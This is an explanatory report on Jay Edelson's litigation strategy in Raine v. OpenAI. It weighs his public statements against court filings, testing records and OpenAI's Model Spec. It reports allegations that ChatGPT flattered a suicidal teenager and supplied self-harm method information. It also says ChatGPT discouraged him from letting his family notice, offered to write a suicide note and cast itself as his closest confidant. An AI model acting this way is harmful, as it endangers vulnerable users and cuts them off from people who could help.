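# Jay Edelson's public statements and strategy on suing AI companies

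## Jay Edelson, the Raine lawsuit and the law it relies on

Jay Edelson is an American plaintiffs' lawyer who has spent most of his career suing technology companies. Since August 2025 he has represented the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Their case, Raine v. OpenAI, was the first wrongful death lawsuit against the company. Edelson has argued it in court, on television, in magazine interviews and in statements to reporters.

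Jay Edelson founded his firm, Edelson PC, in Chicago in 2007. The firm brings class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same grievance, and mass torts, in which many injured people bring separate claims against one defendant. By 2015 it had gone after Amazon, Apple and Google over privacy, according to *Jay Edelson, The Class-Action Lawyer Who May Be Tech’s Least Friended Man*, a New York Times profile reposted by Consumer Watchdog.

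The firm also has a laboratory of computer forensic engineers. Edelson told Lawdragon, a legal trade publication, in January 2026 that the laboratory grew out of the firm's loss in a big case against Microsoft, in which the other side understood the technology far better. The engineers now look for products that are failing people and pitch lawsuits to the lawyers. They also explain the technology to Edelson, who admits he is not the most technical person in the building. When an explanation works on him, he reuses it with judges and juries. The Raine case "came to us", he said, rather than starting in the laboratory.

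The Facebook face-recognition case shows how the firm likes to work. In 2008 Illinois passed a law that forbids companies to collect scans of people's faces without their consent. Facebook later began making face templates from users' photographs to suggest whom to "tag" in them, and Edelson's firm sued under the Illinois law. In a profile by Fortune (2019), while the case was still pending, Edelson said that years of corporate privacy failures had led judges to see such claims "as important rather than just confusing". Facebook agreed to pay $650 million, a judge approved the settlement in 2021, and hundreds of similar suits followed.

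Edelson's AI cases only loosely follow his Facebook case, which his admirers present as the model for them because it applied an old law to a new technology. The Illinois law used against Facebook explicitly covers face scans, but in April 2025 California had no comparable rule for how a chatbot must answer a suicidal teenager. The Raines therefore have to rely mainly on general injury law, which judges have developed over decades of cases about cars, machines and household goods.

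### The case in brief

Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025, for themselves and their son's estate. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman personally, and up to ten employees and ten investors whose names the parents did not yet know. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the Tech Justice Law Project's press release that day, lists Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project as the family's lawyers. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy organization that sues over harmful technology, has since left the case. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against products built to hold people's attention, supplied technical expertise.

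Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the October 2025 revision of the parents' claims, gives the fullest account of what they allege. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Late that autumn he started writing to it about anxiety, loneliness and the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The parents allege that its replies validated whatever he wrote, invited him to go on, and gradually took the place of his family. In one reply, ChatGPT described itself as knowing him better than his brother did.

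His parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT also gave him information about ways to end his life. He told it about suicide attempts, and some of its replies discouraged him from letting his family see the signs. His daily use rose from under an hour in December to nearly four hours by March. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The parents say nothing then ended the conversations or alerted them. They found the conversations only after his death on April 11, when they searched his phone.

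On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a blog post outlining safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its formal answer in November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. That last figure does not contradict the 377 flags, since both sides are drawing on the same very long record of conversations. A reader who has seen only the passages each side chose cannot tell which selection is fairer.

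### What the Raines have to prove

"At its core, this is a product liability case," Edelson told Lawdragon. Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Suppose the lid of a pressure cooker comes off while there is still steam inside, and the steam burns the cook. If the latch on that one cooker was cracked, the fault lies in how the factory made it. If every cooker of that model lets the lid turn under pressure, the model has a design defect.

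The cook who sues over the cooker's design must show that the cooker had the flaw when it left the maker, that she used it in a way the maker could have foreseen, and that the flaw was a substantial factor in her burn. She does not have to show that anyone at the company was careless, a rule known as strict liability.

California has two tests for whether a design is defective, and Edelson PC pleads both. A design fails the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as when the lid of a pressure cooker flies off. It fails the second if the danger in the design outweighs its benefits. If a one-dollar lock would have held the lid down, the maker would struggle to defend leaving it out.

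Under the first test, the Raines argue that no reasonable consumer would expect GPT-4o, used as a homework helper, to become a troubled minor's confidant and then give him instructions for self-harm, or expect its safety features to weaken in normal use. OpenAI partly supported the point about weakening when it told Fox News (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions". For the second test, the parents need an equivalent of the dollar lock. They say that earlier versions of ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI kept using hard refusals for requests that would infringe copyright.

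Failure to warn is a separate claim that the seller knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users. The cook would have to show that the maker knew, or could have known, that the lid might open, and that a proper warning would have made a difference. The Raines say a warning about emotional dependence would have led them to monitor or stop their son's use of ChatGPT.

The parents bring both complaints a second time as negligence, which requires carelessness. A jury would compare OpenAI's conduct with that of a reasonable company, and the allegation that OpenAI cut its safety testing short matters most to these claims. The negligence claims also serve as a backup, because strict liability applies to products and it is not settled that a chatbot is one. BAM Law's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*, a law firm's note on the case,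 treats that as a central issue. The parents' lawyers evidently saw the problem, since the complaint calls GPT-4o a "mass-market product and/or product-like software". If a court held that ChatGPT was a service, or a stream of words, the strict liability claims could fail while the negligence claims continued.

Three claims remain. The unfair business practices claim is against the OpenAI companies but not Altman. It rests on a California statute that lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws. The Raines cite the crime of encouraging a suicide and the rules against practicing psychology without a license. If they win this claim, they would get a refund of Adam's subscription and, far more important to them, court orders changing how ChatGPT works. The wrongful death claim is for the parents' own loss. A "survival action" carries forward the claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

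Causation looks like the hardest part of the parents' case. The cause of the cook's burns is clear in the cooker example, but a suicide usually has many causes, and OpenAI relies on this in its answer. The law requires the parents to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, not the only cause, but they still have to persuade a jury that it was more than a place where an already suicidal boy wrote down his thoughts.

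In public, Edelson emphasizes what OpenAI knew, which a design defect claim does not require him to prove. He told Lawdragon that the firm could prove OpenAI "knew specifically that this was a dangerous product". Knowledge helps establish failure to warn and negligence, but it matters most for punitive damages, which a jury can add to punish a defendant who consciously disregarded other people's safety. When Edelson says "knew" or "reckless", he is therefore arguing about both whether OpenAI should pay and how much.

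American injury lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, which means they take a share of what the client recovers and nothing if the case is lost. In a typical arrangement, the lawyer bears the full cost of the lawsuit and receives around 20 to 30 percent of the gains, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research. The reviewer argues that such lawyers tend to spend too little on their cases because they pay for all of the work and keep only a fraction of the result. The arrangement lets a family with no money for lawyers sue a very large company. It also gives the lawyer a direct financial stake in the outcome, which is relevant when weighing what the lawyer says on television.

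### How far to trust what Edelson says

Judges tell juries that what lawyers say is not evidence, and the same caution applies to Edelson's public statements about what happened inside OpenAI. Those claims are only as reliable as the documents behind them. His statements are good evidence, however, of what the Raines intend to prove and how he wants people to see the case.

The complaint is the most useful place to check Edelson's claims. It quotes Adam's conversations from logs that OpenAI also holds, so OpenAI could easily expose a misquotation. The complaint's account of OpenAI's motives and internal arguments is weaker, because the parents make those allegations "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for things that plaintiffs believe but do not know first-hand. Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, is partly meant to test such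 allegations.

The August 2025 press release carefully presents its claims as promises about a trial that had not yet happened. Edelson says he will "demonstrate to the jury" that Adam would be alive but for OpenAI's decisions, and the family "expect to submit evidence" that the company's safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o.

Edelson's broadcast interviews are less precise than his court filings. He appeared on CNBC's Squawk Box in the week of the filing and on Fox & Friends on August 29. In the Fox interview, as Fox News quoted it, he placed ChatGPT's offer to write a suicide note on the night Adam died. In the amended complaint, the offer comes five days earlier. The error doesn't affect the substance of the allegation, and anyone talking live about thousands of messages might make it, but it does shorten the time between the offer and Adam's death. Where a television answer and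 a court filing differ, the filing is the better source.

Edelson's written statements to reporters are more exact but just as partisan. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that when OpenAI filed its answer in November, he called it "disturbing" and said that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else". These statements are a reliable record of his position, but finding out what OpenAI argued requires reading OpenAI's own account.

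The long interviews are the best guide to Edelson's thinking, though he may have tailored his remarks to each audience. He told Lawdragon, which has also put him on its lists of leading lawyers, that his firm was enthusiastic about technology and had built its own AI tool, called Chattie. Three months later, a reporter from The Information, a technology news outlet, suggested that his opponents might see him as a gadfly, and Edelson summed up his attitude to the industry with an obscenity. Both statements may well be sincere. His remarks are most credible when they go against his own interests, as when he told Lawdragon about the lost Microsoft case, or conceded that nobody had yet tried a case about AI and a teenager's suicide.

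Edelson also writes a Substack newsletter, "Left Side of the V", where he chooses both the subject and the questions. The title refers to the plaintiff's place to the left of the "v." in a lawsuit's name. Some posts discuss how AI companies use lobbying to escape accountability.

The firm's descriptions of itself call for the most caution. In 2015 Edelson claimed more than $1 billion in settlements, a figure that GigaLaw (2015) called difficult to confirm because many of the agreements were private. Edelson PC's *Curriculum Vitae* now puts the figure at over $5 billion as lead counsel. Its note on the firm's wildfire verdicts says that the judgments are still open to appeal and that the totals include increases courts have not yet ordered. The document claims only that Edelson "co-led" the Facebook settlement.

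On its page about AI cases, which ends with a form for prospective clients, Edelson PC says that it wrote the playbook for suing AI companies and did not "piggyback on existing litigation". Its former partner in the Raine case, the Tech Justice Law Project, has given a different account. In a filing in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the project and other lawyers wrote that the Raine complaint "built in large part" on a case they had brought against Character.AI, another chatbot company, in October 2024, ten months before Raine. They had their own interest in making this claim, because they were asking the court to join Raine to their clients' cases, which the Raines opposed.

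## Edelson's claim that OpenAI rushed a dangerous product to market

The day after the Raines sued, Edelson told Fortune that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

He has made the same argument ever since. He says OpenAI hurried the release to beat Google's Gemini and cut its safety testing short. According to Edelson, the company's safety staff objected, and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, left over the release. He also says OpenAI relaxed a rule that had stopped conversations about self-harm. He argues that Adam Raine would be alive if the company had not made these decisions.

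The claims about testing, staff and Google concern fault, or how badly OpenAI behaved. Whether Adam would have lived concerns causation. The self-harm rule bears on both because it is the alleged decision most closely connected to what ChatGPT wrote to him.

### How long OpenAI tested GPT-4o

Edelson has given different figures for how long OpenAI tested the product. He told TIME, "They did a week of testing instead of months of testing" (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*). Three months later he told Lawdragon that it was weeks instead of months. In the amended complaint, Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, "according to reports". The firm also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

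The one-week figure comes from a July 2024 Washington Post story, which the Sun Journal also ran. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol. One of them complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week and admitted that the timing was "squeezed".

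The week of testing did happen, but it covered only one kind of test. The preparedness team looks for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI defined these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people. The tests were not designed to find out how a chatbot responds to a lonely teenager over several months.

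The story is also more favorable to OpenAI than Edelson's version of it. The Sun Journal reported that even the dismayed employees expected GPT-4o to pass. The preparedness team member said a week was enough, the team had rehearsed beforehand, and that executives had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. The reporters did not say how long the tests should have taken, so the "months" must come from another source. They also did not report that Altman overruled anyone.

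Other testing took much longer. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers had access from early March to late June 2024, from about ten weeks before the May 13 launch to six weeks after it. They tested self-harm among other subjects, and many held conversations of several turns. But the work concentrated on the new voice features, some of which OpenAI held back at launch. For text, which Adam mostly used, the company reported no new risks beyond those it had already described for GPT-4.

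Edelson's better argument about testing concerns the type of test, not the number of days, which he usually stresses on television. Edelson PC compares two sets of scores that OpenAI published for GPT-4o. The model scored 100 percent on refusing self-harm instructions when testers asked a single harmful question, but 73.5 percent in a later test that used conversations of several turns. The firm infers that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single questions before the launch. The red teamers' longer conversations suggest that "almost entirely" is too strong, but the drop in the score is hard to dismiss, and it is consistent with OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

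One quotation Edelson PC uses to show that GPT-4o flattered its users is weaker evidence than it appears, because it concerns an update released after Adam's death. OpenAI admitted that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" when explaining why it had withdrawn the update in late April 2025, about a week after releasing it, as Lawdragon noted. Adam had died on April 11.

GPT-4o came out four months before Adam started using ChatGPT regularly and eleven months before he died. That gap also makes it harder to blame his death on a hurried week in May 2024, but OpenAI had most of a year to run the tests it had missed.

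### Who objected, and why Sutskever left

The family's lawyers said in August 2025 that they expected to prove that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that Sutskever "quit over it", in the words of the Tech Justice Law Project. The amended complaint describes an "immediate exodus" of top safety researchers.

There is decent evidence that some staff objected. The Post's sources described complaints at the time, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned within days of the launch. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. But his team worked on controlling far more advanced AI systems, and his complaint was about OpenAI's priorities in general. Edelson PC also relies on William Saunders, an engineer who described a pattern of rushed safety work. Saunders resigned in February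 2024, according to the Sun Journal, before OpenAI tested GPT-4o that spring.

The claim about Sutskever is the weakest part of Edelson's argument. Sutskever did resign the day after the launch, but he had been absent from the company since November 2023, when he voted to remove Altman and Altman returned within days. In October 2025, Elon Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he left because he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, and declined to elaborate.

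At the Musk trial in May 2026, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate case, quotes that phrase a few lines after the one-week claim. But Sutskever collected the evidence before the board vote of November 2023, six months before GPT-4o existed as a product, so it isn't evidence about the launch, though it may hurt Altman's credibility as a witness.

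Sutskever's testimony could also be biased for or against OpenAI. He runs a competing company, but he still owns a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, as WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported. Edelson could still ask him directly whether GPT-4o had anything to do with his departure, but unless Sutskever says yes, the claim that he "quit over it" is a guess based on two dates.

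### Google and the valuation

Edelson told Lawdragon that OpenAI released GPT-4o quickly "purely for market share". According to his firm, Edelson PC, Altman had planned to release the model later in 2024 but moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14.

The dates fit the claim, and it is plausible that OpenAI wanted to spoil a rival's announcement. But no public document shows that OpenAI changed the date, or why. Internal emails produced in discovery should settle this. Racing a competitor is not unlawful in itself, so the motive would help the Raines only if it explains why OpenAI accepted a risk it knew about.

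Edelson overreaches when he describes OpenAI's financial gain. He told Fortune he expected to prove that the decision to rush the product to market raised OpenAI's valuation "by hundreds of billions of dollars". According to the amended complaint, the valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year, and by January 2026 Edelson was also saying it had passed half a trillion. Fortune (2026) put it at $852 billion by May 2026.

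A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, including its expected future sales. It is not money the company has earned, although Edelson also told Lawdragon that OpenAI "made billions and billions". It also doesn't show how much a single launch contributed. OpenAI's valuation kept climbing after the company made a newer model, GPT-5, the default in August 2025. The figures do show that OpenAI could afford to pay a great deal, which a California jury may consider when it sets punitive damages. OpenAI can ask the judge to keep such figures from the jury until jurors have found that punitive damages are justified.

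### The self-harm rule

Edelson told Lawdragon that ChatGPT once had a "hard stop" if someone mentioned self-harm, and that OpenAI replaced it with an instruction to proceed with caution when it launched GPT-4o. The published documents show that the rule changed in the direction he describes, but it changed in steps, and the earliest version was narrower than a hard stop.

That earliest rule, which Edelson PC reproduces in the amended complaint, dates from July 2022. It told ChatGPT to refuse requests for "inappropriate content" with a reply such as "I can't answer that." Such content included self-harm, which OpenAI defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts of self-harm. The firm reads the rule as a ban on "any discussion of suicide". The rule would presumably cover a request for instructions, but a boy who writes that life feels meaningless is not obviously requesting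 any such content. Even after a refusal, the user can continue the conversation.

The guidelines shaped the models only indirectly. OpenAI explained that human reviewers used them to rate possible answers, and that the models generalized from those ratings. Fortune (2023) reported that the company updated the guidelines in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release. In its August blog post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond with "supportive, empathic language". If so, flat refusals ended more than a year before GPT-4o. OpenAI published the post on the day the Raines sued, so the claim deserves some suspicion, but the company's training records could confirm or refute it.

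On May 8, 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI published the first version of its *Model Spec*, a long document setting out how its models should behave. Edelson relies most on its instruction that, in conversations about mental health, the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". The *Model Spec* also has a flat rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and gives a request for suicide methods as an example of what to refuse.

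*News Alert* (2025), the plaintiffs' one-page summary of their new allegations, describes staying in the conversation as the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm as secondary. OpenAI's document ranks them in the opposite order. It lists the ban among the rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and the line about not quitting the conversation among the defaults, which they can override. A reminder of the ban follows that line. OpenAI also called the document a first draft that it had "not yet used" in its current form, although parts of it came from earlier training guidelines. Its publication five days before the launch therefore does not prove that OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behavior that week.

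OpenAI's next revision, *Model Spec* (2025), came out on February 12, 2025, two months before Adam's death. It put self-harm under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations", separate from the list of disallowed content, and strengthened "should not change or quit" to "should never". Edelson's phrase "proceed with caution" evidently comes from this revision, though he attaches it to the launch nine months earlier. But the revision kept the ban word for word, and it kept the refusal in the example, adding a crisis line. The plaintiffs' summary is therefore misleading when it says OpenAI downgraded the ban to mere care, and they concede in the complaint that the ban remained.

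Edelson PC confuses the two revisions of the Model Spec. The amended complaint dates OpenAI's removal of the refusal rule to May 2024 in one paragraph and February 2025 in another. Elsewhere the firm writes that the Model Spec still commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. It also blames the rushed launch for a rule against asking users what they intend, but the May 2024 draft encouraged clarifying questions. The rule against using them to decide whether to refuse appears in the February 2025 version, in a passage about illegal behavior.

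Edelson's criticism still holds despite these errors because it does not depend on the date. "If you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems," he told TIME. A model that must never leave the conversation and must never help with self-harm has to give a safe reply every time, for hours, to someone who keeps asking, which is harder than declining. OpenAI could answer that a person in crisis may need more than a refusal. The clinicians whose open letter Edelson PC cites seem to agree in part, since they wanted ChatGPT to tell the user it is not human and refer them to a trusted person or a crisis line.

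The worst replies alleged in the complaint broke OpenAI's published rules, old and new, which is a harder problem for Edelson. In the version dated April 11, 2025, coincidentally the day Adam died, OpenAI acknowledged that the models in use did not yet fully reflect the rules. That suggests OpenAI could not make its product follow them, which may be enough to show a design defect but is less helpful for showing that the company chose the result.

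### From recklessness to intent

In August 2025, the Raines mainly accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o without adequate testing. In their amended complaint of October 22, they alleged that OpenAI had twice deliberately removed protections to keep users talking. According to their lawyers' summary, this changed the theory of the case from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". Edelson told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

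"Intentional" here describes the decision to change the rules. Edelson PC does not allege that anyone at OpenAI wanted Adam to die. The practical difference is mostly in the damages. Ostrovsky explained that the new theory could raise them, but that the lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

To win punitive damages, the Raines must prove this conscious disregard, which California law counts as malice, by clear and convincing evidence. That is a higher standard than the "more likely than not" that applies to the rest of their case. Against a company, they must also show that an officer, director or senior manager took part in the conduct or approved it. This is probably why the allegation that Altman personally overruled his staff matters so much to Edelson, and why the lack of public evidence for it is a problem.

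If the Raines cannot prove malice, they can still win on design defect or negligence and recover ordinary damages. But Edelson's side has promised much more. Dupré's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen’s Death* quotes a statement that OpenAI weakened its safeguards "with full knowledge that they would lead to innocent deaths". No public document comes close to supporting that claim.

The new theory is also hard to reconcile with the old one. If OpenAI barely tested GPT-4o, it may not have known how the model would behave, which suggests carelessness. If it knew and went ahead anyway, the length of the testing hardly matters. Lawyers may plead both theories, and OpenAI could have learned by February what it didn't know in May. But the complaint treats the weakening of safeguards in long conversations as a defect that OpenAI hid, then later calls OpenAI's discussion of it a "distraction"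 from the deliberate rule change. Edelson will probably have to choose which of these to put first when he addresses a jury.

### Whether Adam Raine would otherwise be alive

Edelson has promised to show a jury that Adam would be alive but for OpenAI's decisions. The complaint alleges, in legal terms, that GPT-4o was a "substantial factor" in his death. The two claims are similar because California courts generally do not treat conduct as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

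In their summary, the lawyers cite figures to link the rule change to Adam's death. In January 2025 he had a few dozen chats a day, and 1.6 percent contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and 17 percent did. The February revision falls between those dates, but much else happened in that time, and a boy whose depression was getting worse would produce the same pattern. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January, before the revision.

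Adam's conversations with ChatGPT are better evidence. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it, and offered itself as the first place where someone would really see him. A jury could conclude that he still hoped to be rescued and that a different answer might have led to his rescue.

OpenAI disputed that inference in its formal answer of November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law, the company argued that a full reading of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. OpenAI cites his earlier suicidal thoughts, which the Raines can hardly dispute, since their own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that people he trusted ignored his repeated cries for help, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers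 US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). An encyclopedia article, *Raine v. OpenAI*, lists further defenses, including that he sought advice on a suicide forum and pretended that his questions were about a fictional character.

His history, the forum and the ignored cries for help bear on causation, since they suggest he might have died whatever ChatGPT wrote. They do not settle the question, because the law does not excuse a defendant when the victim was already fragile, and a product can cause the death of someone who had long been at risk. His remark that others ignored him could even support the Raines' claim that ChatGPT had become his main confidant.

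The more than 100 referrals to crisis resources and trusted people are relevant to both fault and causation. On fault, they show that some safeguards worked, so OpenAI cannot simply have stopped caring. But they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger and carried on. On causation, OpenAI can argue that Adam had the right advice and did not take it, and the Raines can reply that the same product was undermining that advice.

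OpenAI's allegation that Adam breached the terms of use is an argument that he was at fault. It could reduce the damages if a jury assigned him part of the blame, though a company that sells a homework helper can foresee that teenagers will not always follow its rules. Edelson replied that OpenAI was finding fault in everyone else. That reply is effective on fault, especially against this part of OpenAI's answer, but it does not address Adam's years of suicidal thoughts. To address those, Edelson will need psychiatrists who can tell a jury what Adam would probably have done if ChatGPT had answered him differently.

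## The changes Edelson has demanded from OpenAI, Altman and lawmakers

Besides seeking damages, Edelson called on OpenAI in September 2025 to withdraw ChatGPT unless Sam Altman would vouch for its safety. He wants Altman held personally responsible for Adam Raine's death. His firm has also worked with lawmakers in Washington and California on new rules for chatbots.

### Vouch for ChatGPT or withdraw it

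OpenAI announced parental controls on September 2, 2025, a week after the Raines sued. Parents would be able to link their account to their child's, switch off features such as memory and chat history, and receive an alert if ChatGPT detected "acute distress". The company also said it had been assembling a council of experts on young people and mental health.

Edelson replied the next day in a statement that Quartz reported. He dismissed the announcement as "vague promises and public relations" and accused Altman of "hiding behind the company's blog". He said Altman should either say without reservation that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw it at once. He added that OpenAI did not need an expert panel to tell it that GPT-4o was dangerous.

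The statement combines a request about GPT-4o, a single model that OpenAI had already replaced as the default with GPT-5, with a much broader one about ChatGPT, the whole service. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, most of whom wanted help with writing or practical advice.

The word "vague" described OpenAI's first promise better than its second. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI said only that parental controls would come "soon", according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, a digest of the news coverage. The September announcement described specific features, and OpenAI launched the controls that month. In its March 2026 *Update on mental health related work*, OpenAI promised further safeguards. One would let an adult name a "trusted contact" for OpenAI to notify if the adult seemed to need support (Pinkston, 2026).

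OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers in August 2025, days after replacing it, because many of them complained. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that few people still chose it. Edelson got the smaller of his two requests five months late and without the admission he wanted.

In their complaint, the Raines ask the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parents' consent for minors, and tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT would have to refuse questions about suicide methods in a way users could not get around, and end the conversation when the subject came up. OpenAI would also have to warn users about psychological dependence and submit to quarterly checks by an independent monitor. The Raines do not seek a ban on ChatGPT.

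OpenAI's parental controls partly meet the demand for alerts, but they work only if a parent links the accounts, and the Raines thought their son was using ChatGPT for homework. A mandatory alert would have reached them anyway. The order to end conversations is harder to defend, because ending a conversation with a teenager in crisis is not obviously safer than continuing it.

New safety features can also help the Raines in court. California does not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products. So Edelson could show a jury the parental controls as evidence that OpenAI could have built them sooner.

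### Altman as a defendant

Edelson PC has named Altman in Raine and in later cases, including the lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Edelson PC, 2026).

A chief executive is not liable for everything the company does wrong. In the leading California case on the point, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a resident of a condominium complex with a crime problem put up outdoor lights after a burglary. The owners' association ordered her to remove them, and an intruder attacked her in the dark. The California Supreme Court let her sue the association's directors personally because she alleged that they knew about the danger and had made the decision that exposed her to it.

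Under that ruling, the Raines must show that Altman directed or took part in the conduct that harmed Adam, or that he knew or should have known of a hazard under his control and unreasonably failed to act. Neither his job title nor a general wish to beat Google is enough. The allegation that best fits the test is that he overruled staff who wanted more time for safety testing, but it is thinly supported.

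OpenAI can afford any likely verdict, so money is probably not the main reason to sue Altman. Naming him as a defendant makes it easier to question him under oath. Courts often excuse top executives from testifying if they have no personal knowledge of the dispute, but a defendant accused of making the key decision himself can hardly claim that. A finding against Altman would also help the Raines win punitive damages from the company.

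Edelson has publicly demanded that Altman either call ChatGPT safe or withdraw it. The demand was clever but unrealistic, because neither option was attractive to Altman. If he had called ChatGPT safe without qualification, Edelson could have read that statement to the jury alongside OpenAI's admission that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Withdrawing ChatGPT would have looked like a confession.

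Edelson is no longer alone in pursuing Altman personally. In October 2026, the Texas attorney general sued both OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they broke consumer protection law with a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Texas is relying on a different kind of law, so its lawsuit does little to show whether Altman is liable to the Raines.

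### The memorial records

By October 2025 OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for all documents about memorial services for Adam, including videos, photographs, eulogies, attendance lists and guestbooks, according to Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*, which drew on a Financial Times report. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment", according to Above the Law's *OpenAI Asks Grieving Family For Funeral Guest List, Pictures, Videos* (2025). In November Edelson told The Atlantic that going after grieving parents was "despicable".

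Lapowsky reported in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, an early 2026 article for the news site Transformer, that OpenAI also sought the extended family's mental health records and the family's communications with the media.

OpenAI has defended its approach only in general terms. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it promised to treat such cases with care and respect, and in a December 17 update it spoke of "only seeking information that’s relevant to the case".

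Some of what OpenAI asked for is probably relevant, though video of the mourners is the hardest item to justify. The Raines allege that ChatGPT took the place of Adam's family and friends, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason to find the people who knew him and ask how isolated he was. His parents' relationship with him is also part of the case, because they are claiming for its loss. But OpenAI could get the names by asking for a list of his friends, relatives and teachers. Above the Law accepted that contacting people close to Adam made sense but doubted that a memorial service was the place to look for them.

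Edelson also suggested a motive, telling Lapowsky, "Their point is: We are going to make this litigation hell for you." He said many of the questions resembled "oppo research", the political practice of digging up damaging facts about an opponent, and pointed to Chris Lehane, a former Clinton White House operative who runs OpenAI's global affairs. Edelson admitted that he had no evidence Lehane was involved, and OpenAI said Lehane had no part in its legal strategy in the case.

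Some circumstantial evidence supports the broader complaint. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its plan to become a for-profit company. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of a lawyer for Encode, a small AI safety group. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". Large companies often ask for far more than they expect to get, so the requests to the Raines could be aggressive without being meant to make them give up.

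OpenAI was more restrained with Adam's conversations and filed the transcripts under seal, out of public view. It said the Raines then chose to keep only part of them sealed. The family evidently expected the public to sympathize with Adam after reading more of what he and ChatGPT wrote, or was at least willing to take the risk.

### Congress and California

Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, appeared at the same hearing. Edelson PC represented the Raines at the hearing and claims that the testimony helped "catalyze" two federal bills, the GUARD Act and the AI LEAD Act.

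Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. Future plaintiffs would then not have to argue that a chatbot is a product, as the Raines must under existing law.

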